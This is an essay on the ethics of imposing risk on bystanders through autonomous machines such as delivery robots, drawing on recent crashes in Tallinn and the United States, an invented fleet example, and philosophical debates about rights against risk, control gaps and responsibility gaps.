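# Duties to third parties when control over an AI system is inadequate

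## Third parties, control and imposed risk

AI systems that act in the physical world, such as driverless cars and delivery robots, sometimes injure third parties, people who face a system's risks but do not make, run or use it. The standard example is a pedestrian in the path of a driverless car. The ethics of third-party risk concerns what designers, companies and regulators owe these people, especially when nobody has enough control over what the system does. It grows out of the question of what right anyone has to expose bystanders to a machine's mistakes.

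On the evening of 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. According to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, the driver of an approaching city bus braked sharply but still hit the robot, and several standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured. The robot touched none of them, and they had no part in its work for the delivery company Bolt.

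Similar complaints have come from the United States. 이 (2026), in *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*, a report for the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, described a 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City who plans to sue over a crash in October 2025. He alleges that an Uber Eats robot cut in front of him as he rode home from work and that he went over the handlebars, suffering a concussion and a broken collarbone. The manufacturer, Avride, answered that it programs its vehicles to follow traffic law strictly, and went further on its website, promising that collisions with people never happen. In Arizona, a woman has already sued a delivery-robot company over a robot that she says repeatedly struck and injured her, as Cortright reported in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026). A handful of cases can't show how common such injuries are, and two of these rest on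 what the injured people allege, but they do show that the people who get hurt are third parties.

The Jersey City cyclist also recalled waking up one day to find the robots everywhere, as in a science-fiction film. Nobody had consulted him. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) uses two terms from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that fit his position. People who decide to use an AI system take a risk, while the people affected by that decision face a danger, which comes to them from outside. The cyclist did choose to cycle, but he could have avoided them only by staying off the streets, which is a lot to ask of someone who gets nothing from the robots.

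Experts see the same split between the people AI endangers and the people who can reduce the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk, held over three anonymous rounds. On a five-point scale, the panel's median rating for the vulnerability of "affected stakeholders" was 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, but for their responsibility it was only 2 to 3 on most. Developers of general-purpose AI got 4 to 5 for responsibility. These ratings are opinions, and the survey's definition of responsibility combines having a duty, having the skills to act and having caused the harm. Its affected stakeholders also include consumers and employees, so the group is wider than third parties. The low responsibility rating still seems reasonable for third parties such as the bus passengers in Tallinn,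 who could hardly have been expected to fix the robot.

Being a third party is a role that the same person can hold at some times and not at others. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) classifies people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and calls these roles "distinct but compatible". Someone who orders dinner by robot on Friday may meet a robot carrying a stranger's dinner on Saturday. She is then as much a bystander as anyone else on the pavement, though she, perhaps unlike her neighbour, has had some benefit in return for the risk.

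### Risk, error and accident

The word "risk" needs defining because it has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five that are common in technical fields: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the fact that a decision-maker knows the probabilities. The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That is close to what a bystander cares about, but it leaves out who bears the harm. For example, the expected number of injuries could be two a year whether the danger is spread across a city or concentrated on one street.

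Probability and severity also leave out what the person creating the risk is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares throwing a brick down on somebody from a high building with throwing one down without first checking whether anybody is below. The second thrower doesn't aim at anyone, but even if the brick lands on empty ground, he has imposed a risk on the people in the street, because his action exposed them to a chance of harm. When no harm follows, philosophers call the risk "pure", a usage that *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) adopts.

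Most of the risk that robots impose is pure. Starship Technologies, the company that developed the Tallinn robot, pointed out after the crash that its robots had already passed that same junction more than 4,000 times without trouble, as the Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) reported. The company meant this as reassurance. But if the robots were liable to misread the lights there all along, then people near the junction had been facing a chance of injury on many of those trips, and they had simply been lucky. One failure in about 4,000 passes isn't obviously a good record either. A fleet that made 4,000 such crossings a day and failed at that rate would run a red light about once a day. (A single failure is very weak evidence about the true rate, in both directions.)

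An error occurs when a system does something other than what it should do. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. In Tallinn, a Starship delivery robot's error led to an accident. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot, that the pedestrian and car signals lined up from where it stood, and that its light sensor did not work properly. If the bus had come a minute later, the robot would have made the same error, but nobody would have fallen over. Accidents can also happen without errors. For example, a child might run out from behind a parked van and be hit even though the robot brakes as fast as any machine could.

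Official vocabularies draw a similar line. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential harm. The AI Act's category of "serious incident" covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health. The word "indirectly" matters for people like the bus passengers, who were injured when the driver braked. However, their injuries may not have been serious enough to count. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, classes them as minor.

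### Who controls the machine

The robot in Tallinn steered itself into the road, so in one sense it was in control. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) distinguish causal control, the power that an agent or machine has over what happens, from moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A person who waits at a red light can see that crossing would endanger the people on the bus, and can stop for their sake. A robot stops because its software has classified the light as red. If it does this reliably, it behaves as though the passengers mattered to it, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that it emulates moral control. A bystander has no reason to mind whether the consideration is real or imitated, so long as the robot stops. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the term "control gap" for cases where a machine's causal control falls short of the moral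 control it ought to imitate.

Operators directly run or supervise a system while it acts. Enablers, who include designers, software engineers, manufacturers and regulators, shape the system or the conditions of its use. A fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. Delivery robots fall somewhere between fully autonomous machines and those run by operators. Starship says the Tallinn robot waited at the scene for about ten minutes after the crash and then contacted a support team so that it could get off the roadway, though the transport company maintains that it drove off. People could therefore step in, but Starship's explanation does not mention any of them taking part in the decision to cross, and the robot seems to have crossed without human involvement.

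The AI Act uses the word "operator" much more broadly than Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do. Under the Act, the term includes manufacturers, importers and distributors. It also includes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and bring it to market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority in the course of their work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would count several of these as enablers. The Act's 68 definitions do not include one for a person affected by a system, and the Act uses "third-party" to describe independent testing and certification, not bystanders.

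### Duty before the harm, blame after it

"Who is responsible?" can mean who has to prevent a harm or who is to blame once it has happened. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the first responsibility forward-looking and the second backward-looking, and they set three conditions for blame. The agent must be a moral agent, must have performed the action or caused its result, and must have known that it was wrong or have been in a position where it should have known. Even then, the agent may not be to blame, because an overriding obligation can justify the action and an excuse such as coercion or innocent ignorance can remove the blame for it. Small children are exempt altogether because they don't have enough moral control yet, and on the usual view of today's machines a delivery robot is exempt for the same reason.

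Breaching a duty is different from being to blame for an injury. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has breached a duty, although there is no injury to blame him for. If a sober and careful driver hits a pedestrian because the sun was in her eyes, there may be nobody to blame for the injury. Blame can also rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of doing any better at the moment of a crash, but he could have decided, while still sober, not to drive. When a machine causes harm, the earlier choice may have been someone else's. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They deny that there are responsibility gaps, cases in which blame is fitting for what a machine did but no human can be blamed.

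Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also write that if an accident is blameless, the risk behind it was within the acceptable range. This inference looks too quick, because their own list of excuses includes innocent ignorance. Suppose an engineer could not have known about a fault in a robot's sensor. She is blameless, but the robot may still be exposing a whole street to far more danger than anyone should have to put up with. Her ignorance excuses her without making the street safer, so the absence of blame can't prove that a risk was acceptable.

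For the same reason, the duty applies even while blame is still in dispute. Whether or not Starship should have foreseen the billboard and the aligned signals, it had to act once it knew about them. The Machine Record notes that Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The bystander's question is about this duty, so she can ask it before anything has gone wrong and is owed an answer even if nothing ever does.

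### An invented fleet of delivery robots

Real cases rarely come with the numbers needed for a moral judgement, so the following example uses invented figures. In a city of 500,000 people, delivery robots drive 10 million km a year. For comparison, Starship's real robots have covered 24 million km in total, across seven countries. The invented fleet seriously injures 0.2 bystanders per million km, or two people a year, all of whom live in the city.

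Half of these injuries occur among 5,000 residents who are blind or use wheelchairs. This concentration is hypothetical but plausible, because blind people would have difficulty noticing a low, quiet machine and wheelchair users couldn't step off the kerb to let it pass.

These figures give each resident's individual risk, which is the chance that a particular person is harmed in a given period, here a year. Two injuries among 500,000 people give an average risk of 4 in a million. The 5,000 most exposed residents suffer one injury a year between them, so each faces a risk of 200 in a million. The other injury falls on the remaining 495,000 people, whose risk is about 2 in a million. This assumes that everyone within a group is equally exposed, which would not be true in a real city. Almost nobody faces the average risk, which is double what most residents face and a fiftieth of what a blind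 resident faces.

There is also a fix, which costs 600,000 euros a year and cuts injuries by three quarters. The service has 100,000 customers, so the fix would cost each of them 6 euros a year. If it works equally well for both groups, the figures change as follows:

| | People | Serious injuries a year | Individual risk a year | Individual risk with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind residents and wheelchair users | 5,000 | 1 | 200 in a million | 50 in a million |
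| Everyone else | 495,000 | 1 | about 2 in a million | about 0.5 in a million |
| Whole city | 500,000 | 2 | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |

Some of the 5,000 may well be customers, and home delivery may be worth more to a person who finds shopping difficult than it is to most people. The people who benefit and the people who bear the risk may therefore overlap.

Does running this fleet without the fix wrong anybody? The first question is whether the company must justify a chance of injury to the great majority whom no robot will ever hit. If it must, the next questions are where control over the robots falls short, how much risk the company may impose, and whether it can show that it stays below that level. Those need answers before we can ask which of the people behind the robots must act and whether they should repair the fleet, restrict it or take it off the streets. Even the repaired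 fleet would seriously injure someone every two years on average, so the last question is what they owe that person.

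## Deciding whether a mere risk needs justifying

A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that the man did more than act badly, because his act looks just like an infringement of her rights. No amount of fun could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him afterwards.

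The right he infringed can't be her right that others not harm her, because she came to no harm. The natural suggestion is that she also has a right that others not expose her to a risk of harm. McCarthy (1997) defends this suggestion in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, where he calls it the Risk Thesis and applies it to every risk, however small. If McCarthy is right, the invented delivery company owes a justification even to the residents whom no robot ever hits.

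The company might answer that those people were never in danger. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a toxin makes a quarter of adults ill because of something in their constitution, and nobody can tell in advance who they are. Perry held that each worker who breathes it either has the trait or doesn't, so "25%" reflects only our ignorance and not a fact about any one of them. Steigleder replies with the case of a man who finds a pistol on a table, doesn't know whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be empty, so the companion was never in danger, but the man still shouldn't have done it, because beforehand he had to assume that it might be loaded. This reply seems right, and it applies well to robots, since their makers can't know in advance which pedestrian a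 robot will fail to see.

The problem with the Risk Thesis is its breadth. Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by asking how slight a chance of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them. Smith gives the example of a man who uses a toaster. Each use carries a chance, on the order of one in billions, of a fire that kills his neighbour. If any chance is enough, the man violates his neighbour's rights whenever he makes toast, but presumably the neighbour has no right that he not make it. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, uses the term "Paralysis Problem" for the worry that a right against risk seems to forbid all ordinary activities.

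Dropping the right isn't attractive either, because then the roulette player has infringed nothing. Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, also points out that people create and could control the typical risks of modern life, so these risks call for moral assessment. Unlike lightning, robots are on the pavement because somebody chose to put them there, so somebody has to answer for the risk.

### Counting only high risks

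Nozick doubted that a rights theorist could solve this problem by saying that people have a right only against high risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that the rights tradition treats even the theft of a penny or a pin as a violation. Since the tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, setting a minimum probability for risks seems arbitrary.

Smith tests the repair on two cases. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance that he kills the sleeper is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, so under the repair he no longer infringes her right. But a bystander could still use force to stop him, and his enjoyment still wouldn't justify the risk. With enough revolvers, the risk would be smaller than the risk from toast.

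Smith's other case, which he takes from McCarthy, involves a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical on the quiet. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful dose. If he tips it into the river, each of a million people downstream faces a chance of 1 in a million. Put the threshold anywhere between those two figures, and the pond infringes a right while the river infringes none. Now take the million people together. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them suffers harm is

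1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63% (Smith prints 64%). The threshold view therefore favours the option that is about 630 times as likely to hurt somebody.

The invented fleet case has the same structure as the river case. Its 495,000 less exposed residents each face a risk of about 2 in a million a year, and the chance that at least one of them suffers a serious injury in a given year is again about 63%. Under a threshold of, say, 10 in a million a year, the 5,000 blind residents and wheelchair users would have a complaint and everyone else would not, although each group can expect one injury a year.

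A threshold view also has to settle what counts as one action. A blind resident's annual risk of 200 in a million, spread over the fleet's 10 million km, is 1 in 50 billion per kilometre. Each delivery taken alone looks harmless, so a company could get under any threshold by dividing its activity finely enough. *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* defends a more refined threshold view, which may well do better on the other problems, but any such view has to specify the period and the set of actions over which risks add up. For a fleet, the sensible unit is probably the whole operation over a year or more, since that is what the company decides to run.

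### Infringing a right for a good reason

McCarthy keeps the claim that every imposed risk infringes a right, but denies that every imposed risk is therefore wrong. Suppose that a man falls suddenly ill and can save his life only by taking a little of a drug from his neighbour, who has plenty but is away on holiday. He may take it, but the drug is hers and he owes her something for it afterwards, which suggests that he justifiably infringed her right. McCarthy's rough rule is that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

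To apply the rule to risks, McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm burdens someone as much as the certainty of a one-unit harm. The greater the burden, the greater the benefit needed to justify it. A little leisure is enough to justify many everyday risks, but speeding needs a reason like getting a critically injured passenger to hospital, and in normal circumstances no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. Dumping the chemical in the river no longer seems to avoid the rule, because it infringes a million people's rights, though McCarthy admits that nobody has a settled theory of how rights add up. The polluter in his example also had a safe way to dispose of the chemical but found that option expensive. The delivery company is in roughly the same position, since it could buy the fix and hasn't.

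Smith objects that if making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, and a fondness for toast is enough to justify it, then rights can't carry much weight. Someone can agree that rights sometimes give way, as in the case of the drug, and still think that wanting toast is the wrong sort of reason for infringing them. McCarthy anticipated the objection. He suspects that people take risks too lightly, above all tiny risks to very large numbers of people, and that rights lose their force when people multiply them and treat every one as absolute. Holm finds neither the threshold nor the appeal to non-absolute rights satisfactory, and thinks the Paralysis Problem looks fatal unless someone can supply an adequate threshold.

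That verdict seems too pessimistic for judging a fleet. Everybody in this debate agrees that making toast is permissible, but they disagree about why. The disagreement matters in practice for people like the 495,000, who may have no claim on the company under a threshold view. McCarthy's view gives each of them a small claim, and half a million small claims could add up to a serious demand. His view does better here, though "right" is too strong a word for what each person has.

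Roulette is a harder case for McCarthy. He imagines a man who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which imposes a one in a million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. The drive is permissible. In a second case, the man gets the same pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with a million-chambered gun. Many people find this impermissible, although the burden and the benefit are the same. McCarthy suggests that intentions make the difference, because the player intends to impose the risk while the driver only foresees it.

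Smith uses two cases to show that intention can't be what separates roulette from toast. In the first, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He only wants his breakfast and has no wish to endanger her, but he is hardly any better than the original player. In the second, a man who doesn't want toast runs his toaster purely in the hope of endangering his neighbour. He is malicious, but nobody may break his fingers to stop him. The point matters for companies, which almost never intend to endanger anyone. If intention made the difference, the risks they impose would almost always be treated like the risk of making toast.

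### Normic risk and known error rates

Smith thinks that the two acts impose different kinds of risk. If a man's toaster started a fire that killed his neighbour, people would expect an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Nobody would need one if the roulette player killed the sleeper, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could as easily have been in that one as in any other. Probabilistic risk, the familiar kind, grows with the probability of the harm. Smith calls the other kind normic risk, which is greater when the harm would need less special explanation beyond the action itself.

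More formally, Smith ranks possible worlds, or complete ways things could go, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds get rank zero. The abnormality of a harm is the number of ranks between the most normal worlds in which someone performs the action and the most normal worlds in which the action causes the harm. For roulette this number is zero, so the normic risk is as high as it can be, no matter how many revolvers there are. For toast the number is large. A right against high normic risk therefore forbids roulette but not toast. Normality here doesn't depend on frequency. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but nobody has to explain why those numbers came up.

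Normic risk also changes the river case. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to fall ill, there must be some particular person for whom it would be normal, so the polluter can't remove a high normic risk by spreading it over a crowd. But a high fence and stiff penalties for trespass can remove it. Anyone who fell ill would have had to climb the fence, and that would need explaining. The polluter then infringes nobody's right, even if the chemical is so potent that the chance of a victim is still 63%. Smith accepts this result, and thinks that anyone who insists that the river case is always worse should stop trying to derive this from individual rights alone. This is a big concession, because anyone who has to judge a fleet will want to know how many people it will hurt.

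On this test, knowing how often a robot makes an error doesn't settle whether the error needs an explanation. Many robots rely on learned systems, which get their behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by engineers, and testers can measure how often such a system goes wrong. Suppose that a detector misreads one traffic light in 4,000. That error rate is normal for this detector, but a misreading may still need an explanation. Similarly, a toaster manufacturer may know how many of its toasters in a million catch fire, and each fire still calls for an explanation.

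What seems to matter is whether we have to mention anything out of the ordinary to explain the error. Asking only whether it has a cause doesn't help either, because every misreading has one, somewhere in the detector's parameters and the light that reached its camera, and a revolver's spin has causes too. Suppose a detector with a clean lens fails at a typical junction because the scene happened to fall on the wrong side of a boundary the system learned in training. Nothing unusual happened apart from the error, so the case is like Russian roulette. If the lens had cracked, the case would be more like the toaster.

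The crash in Tallinn had both unusual and ordinary elements. Of the causes that Starship suggested, the faulty sensor was unusual, but darkness, a lit billboard and aligned signals are common enough on a city street on an October evening. Once the robot was in the road, an approaching bus and a driver braking were also ordinary events.

The answer also depends on how one describes the action, as Smith acknowledges. According to a review of *Imposing Risk* on the legal site Jotwell, Oberdiek holds that people have a duty to describe the risks they impose in a way that they can justify to others, given the evidence. On this view, Starship could no longer describe a trip across that junction as just another delivery after the crash. It would have been sending a robot to lights that the robot might misread, and a second failure there would have needed very little explanation.

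Many of a learned system's errors are probably normal, not because of its error rate but because they occur in ordinary conditions with nothing broken. Bystanders can therefore answer the defence that such errors hardly ever happen, since the man with 100,000 revolvers could make the same defence. Taken alone, though, the test has implausible implications. A detector that failed once in a trillion lights would be no better than one that failed once in 4,000, so long as both failed in ordinary conditions. Careful drivers would also infringe the rights of everyone they pass, which few people believe, because a driver's wandering attention hardly needs a special explanation. Smith himself treats both kinds of risk as legitimate and allows that there could be a right against each. That combination is more plausible, and it gives a company two ways to improve. It can lower the error rate, or it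 can add an independent safeguard so that an error injures someone only if something else breaks down as well. The safeguard works like the fence by the river but, unlike the fence, also protects people who are careless.

### Narrowed options and other people's power

Oberdiek argues that exposure to a risk matters even to a person who comes through it unhurt, because it narrows her autonomy, the range of acceptable options from which she can make a life. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps around someone, which leaves her fewer places to walk safely even if she never steps in one. In another of his examples, which Steigleder reports, every red car of a certain model explodes in use and no blue one does. A buyer has lost the option of safely driving a red one, whether or not she knows it.

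The account struggles with the case it needs to explain. An earlier review on Jotwell objects that once the revolver has failed to fire, the victim's options go back to what they were. A reader's comment below the review adds a counterexample, comparing a gun that will kill you only if you stay in your chair with a contraption that will kill you if you move at all. The contraption removes nearly every option you have, but if you were planning to sit there for a while, the gun is the greater threat. Steigleder adds that roadworks also narrow people's options. They wrong nobody if the holes are visible and fenced off, so the danger of harm seems to be what matters.

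These objections make it hard to believe that lost options fully explain people's complaints about being put at risk. But a fleet of robots, unlike a single pull of a trigger, is still there the next day. A blind resident who stops walking to the shops because of the robots has lost an option, and she doesn't get it back when a robot misses her. Her sighted neighbour, whose risk is 2 in a million, has probably lost almost nothing. Autonomy therefore explains some people's complaints much better than others'.

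In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) look instead at the relationship between those who impose risks and those who bear them. They begin with Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One of these cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in the test.

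Maheshwari and Nyholm interpret this as a complaint about domination, an idea from republican political theory. An enslaved person whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Risk dominates people in a similar way when their safety depends on someone who can impose it at will and with impunity, and they can't easily escape or contest it. Companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules, and no procedure required them to consult the residents.

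On this account, making the robots safer doesn't fully answer the complaint. Even if the hypothetical company installed its fix tomorrow, the residents would still depend on its willingness to keep the fix running. They would need some control over the decision, such as a say in whether and where the robots drive. But a city could vote fairly for a fleet that was far too dangerous, and the wrong would then have to be something other than domination.

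Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that their account makes it wrong to play frisbee in a park, since players also expose strangers to a slight risk without asking. They answer that domination counts against an action but can be outweighed by the action's benefits. Elsewhere, though, they write that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the first, weaker one is easier to defend. They also concede that domination can't explain every wrongful risk, because the theory they use is about relations between adults. A toddler in a robot's path has as strong a complaint as anyone, but surely not one about her standing as a free citizen.

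### The exemption problem

Hansson's position doesn't depend on choosing between these accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that each person has a defeasible right that others not expose her to risks of harm, such as damage to her health or property. "Defeasible" means that other considerations can override the right, and they must do so quite often for social life to be possible. Hansson calls the task of working out when they do the exemption problem.

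The residents therefore don't have to show that the robots are unacceptably dangerous before the company owes them an explanation, and the company can't refuse one on the ground that each person's share of the risk is small. Steigleder similarly holds that everyone has a right that others not expose them to relevant risks without sufficient reason. He pairs this with a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, since otherwise nobody could do very much. He more or less admits that this leaves open the hard questions of which reasons are sufficient and where the limits lie.

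Several proposals try to fill the gap. McCarthy would weigh the good against the burden. Hansson would ask whether the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This test belongs with the question of what each exposed person could accept. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination.

Consent could also override the right. McCarthy thinks that people who impose risks should generally seek consent first, unless this would be unduly onerous, as it often is when the risk falls on a great many people or on people who can't be identified in advance. A delivery company can't get 500,000 signatures, but it wouldn't be onerous to put its plans to the city council and to the associations that represent blind people and wheelchair users. Their agreement wouldn't amount to each resident's consent, but consulting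 them would give the people at greatest risk a chance to object before the robots arrived.

Whichever test is correct, the company has to apply it to the decision to run its robots without a fix that would prevent three injuries every two years and cost 6 euros a year per customer. The company owes the residents a reason for leaving out the fix. Its customers like having dinner delivered, which may be a good enough reason to run some robots in the city, but it isn't a reason to run them without the fix.

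## Finding where control falls short

A company that has to justify a risk needs to know where the risk comes from. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks look for the source in control gaps. An agent has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Both people and machines can have such gaps.

The model case is a drunk driver. Alcohol makes him slower to see that a cyclist is a reason to brake, and slower to act on that reason once he sees it. He therefore has less moral control than he should when he gets into the car, and he endangers everyone he passes. A sober driver dazzled by the sun doesn't fall short in this way, because she has as much control as anyone could ask of her.

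Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a gap latent if it hasn't yet led to an accident or a mistake. The drunk driver who gets home safely has a latent gap for the whole journey. Starship's robots probably had one too on their earlier trips across the Tallinn junction. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of adequate control, at least when it is short.

A machine's enablers have a duty of moral control, which requires them to ensure that there are no such gaps. This duty is second-order because it concerns whether an agent is in a position to fulfil its other duties. A driver, for example, has a first-order duty not to run people over and a second-order duty not to start the engine in a state in which he can't be trusted to fulfil the first.

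Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a machine may need to emulate more control than we require of people. We might forgive flaws that are part of being human without forgiving the same flaws in a machine that needn't have them. All drivers get tired, for example, but a robot whose attention declined after eight hours would be badly made. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks exempt flaws that are intrinsic to the machine, which seems too generous. Misreading scenes unlike anything in the training data may be as intrinsic to today's learned systems as fatigue is to people. But that seems a weaker excuse for the machine, because people have to get about and nobody has to put a machine with that flaw on a pavement.

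### Missing control and excessive risk

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also write that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses morally unacceptable risks to others. Both definitions can be correct only if they apply to the same cases, and they don't seem to.

Suppose a sober, alert and skilful driver does 120 km/h past a school because he enjoys it. The risk is plainly unacceptable, so he has a control gap on the second definition. But he can recognise that the children matter and slow down for them, so he has full moral control and is using it badly.

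A machine can also meet one definition of control without meeting the other. A delivery robot might never misread a light or bump into anybody, yet have a battery that occasionally explodes. Making the robot more responsive to moral reasons wouldn't prevent the explosions. If we say that it lacks control over its battery, then "control" covers everything that makes a machine safe, and the first definition adds nothing to the second.

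A robot mower that can't tell a child from a molehill emulates almost no moral control, yet it endangers nobody if it works in a locked, walled field. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain this by arguing that a safer setting lowers the amount of control the machine ought to have. Two of their four ways of closing a gap work like this, by reducing the risk instead of improving the agent. But if the required amount of control depends on the risk, nobody can tell whether there is a gap without first knowing what risk is acceptable.

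This affects what it means to say that control gaps are wrong. If a control gap is defined as an unacceptable risk, the claim is true by definition and gives the delivery company no guidance. If a control gap is a shortage of control, the claim is informative, but it needs the further premise that the shortage exposes people to more danger than they should have to bear. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that gaps raise risk and tend to produce accidents for which somebody is to blame. That is usually true, but it's an empirical generalisation with exceptions.

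It seems best to use both ideas but keep them separate. A standard of acceptable risk determines whether bystanders have a complaint, and the search for missing control shows what to repair. Suppose the fix for the invented fleet is a better sensor. The sensor shows that the robots could have more control than they do. Whether they have less than they *should* depends on whether an annual risk of 200 in a million is too high for a blind resident when 6 euros per customer would reduce it to 50 in a million. We can't determine that from the concept of a control gap.

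### A good record and a particular wrong

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, think that this approach lets people off too lightly. They imagine an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If she does something morally wrong, she is still responsible, and her good record earns her no "moral discount". They argue that a tolerably low overall risk likewise can't by itself turn a particular wrong into a mere accident.

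Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, answering a later version of the paper, deny that a machine becomes admissible as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than humans, and repeat that the standard for machines may be higher. This is a fair correction, but it only moves the threshold, and the case of the employee is a problem for any threshold. Suppose the invented fleet meets the strictest standard anyone has proposed. A technician gets a warning that one robot's brakes are failing and ignores it because the fleet's figures are so good. The person that robot hits has a complaint against the technician, however good the fleet's figures are.

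The robot with the failing brakes seems to have had a control gap even though the fleet as a whole did not. If so, a company can't meet its duty just by keeping the fleet adequately controlled on average. It also has to respond to what it knows about a particular machine on a particular day.

### Whether blame can go missing

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's complaint belongs to a longer dispute about whether a machine can do harm that leaves nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias began it in 2004 with a dilemma, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and machines that learn from their surroundings make both very difficult, if not impossible, for humans. So society must either give up such machines or give up holding anyone responsible for what they do. In 2007, Robert Sparrow raised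 the same worry about autonomous weapons, pointing out that a human who did what such a weapon might do would immediately face a war crimes charge.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. Their argument runs as follows, lightly reworded:

1. A machine did something for which blame is fitting.
2. Nobody can blame any human being for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
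4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So (1) and (2) can't both be true.

The first two lines define a responsibility gap. Line 3 reflects how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting". The argument depends most on line 4, which rests on the principle that "reason implies can", meaning that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. This principle is disputable, since a bankrupt seems to have a reason to pay his creditors even when he can't.

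Even if we grant the principle, the argument depends on what "possible" means. Suppose a hit-and-run driver kills a pedestrian and nobody ever finds out who he was. Surely blame is fitting and there is a reason to blame him, but nobody is able to. So if "possible" means that people are actually able to blame someone, line 4 is false. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably reply that the only obstacle is that nobody knows who the driver was, because he deserves blame whether or not anyone learns his name. In that case, "possible" means that somebody deserves the blame.

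Line 4 is much more plausible on this second reading, but the reading does little to rebut people who believe in responsibility gaps. They think that a harm can call for somebody to answer for it even though nobody deserves blame. They can agree that "fitting" was the wrong word for this and still worry, because Matthias's dilemma depends only on the claim that people harmed by machines will sometimes have nobody to blame where people harmed by other people would have had somebody.

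Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car, which may involve a driver, a manufacturer, a software company, another company that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose trips provide data, and agencies that set standards and license drivers. Together, these people might cause an avoidable crash that none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented alone, so each has a legitimate excuse. If this happened regularly, everyone involved would have less incentive to work for safety, victims would be less likely to get compensation, and their anger would have no legitimate target. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, similarly cites self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably predict.

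Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that people either stop looking for blame too early or look for it when there is none. In their view, the crash was either a blameless accident or indirectly the fault of somebody such as a negligent engineer. They also reject Sparrow's comparison with a human soldier, because a machine without moral agency is more like a small child, and nobody thinks that blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase. But a machine is on the street because somebody decided to put it there, which gives us a reason to expect indirect blame far more often than in the toddler's case.

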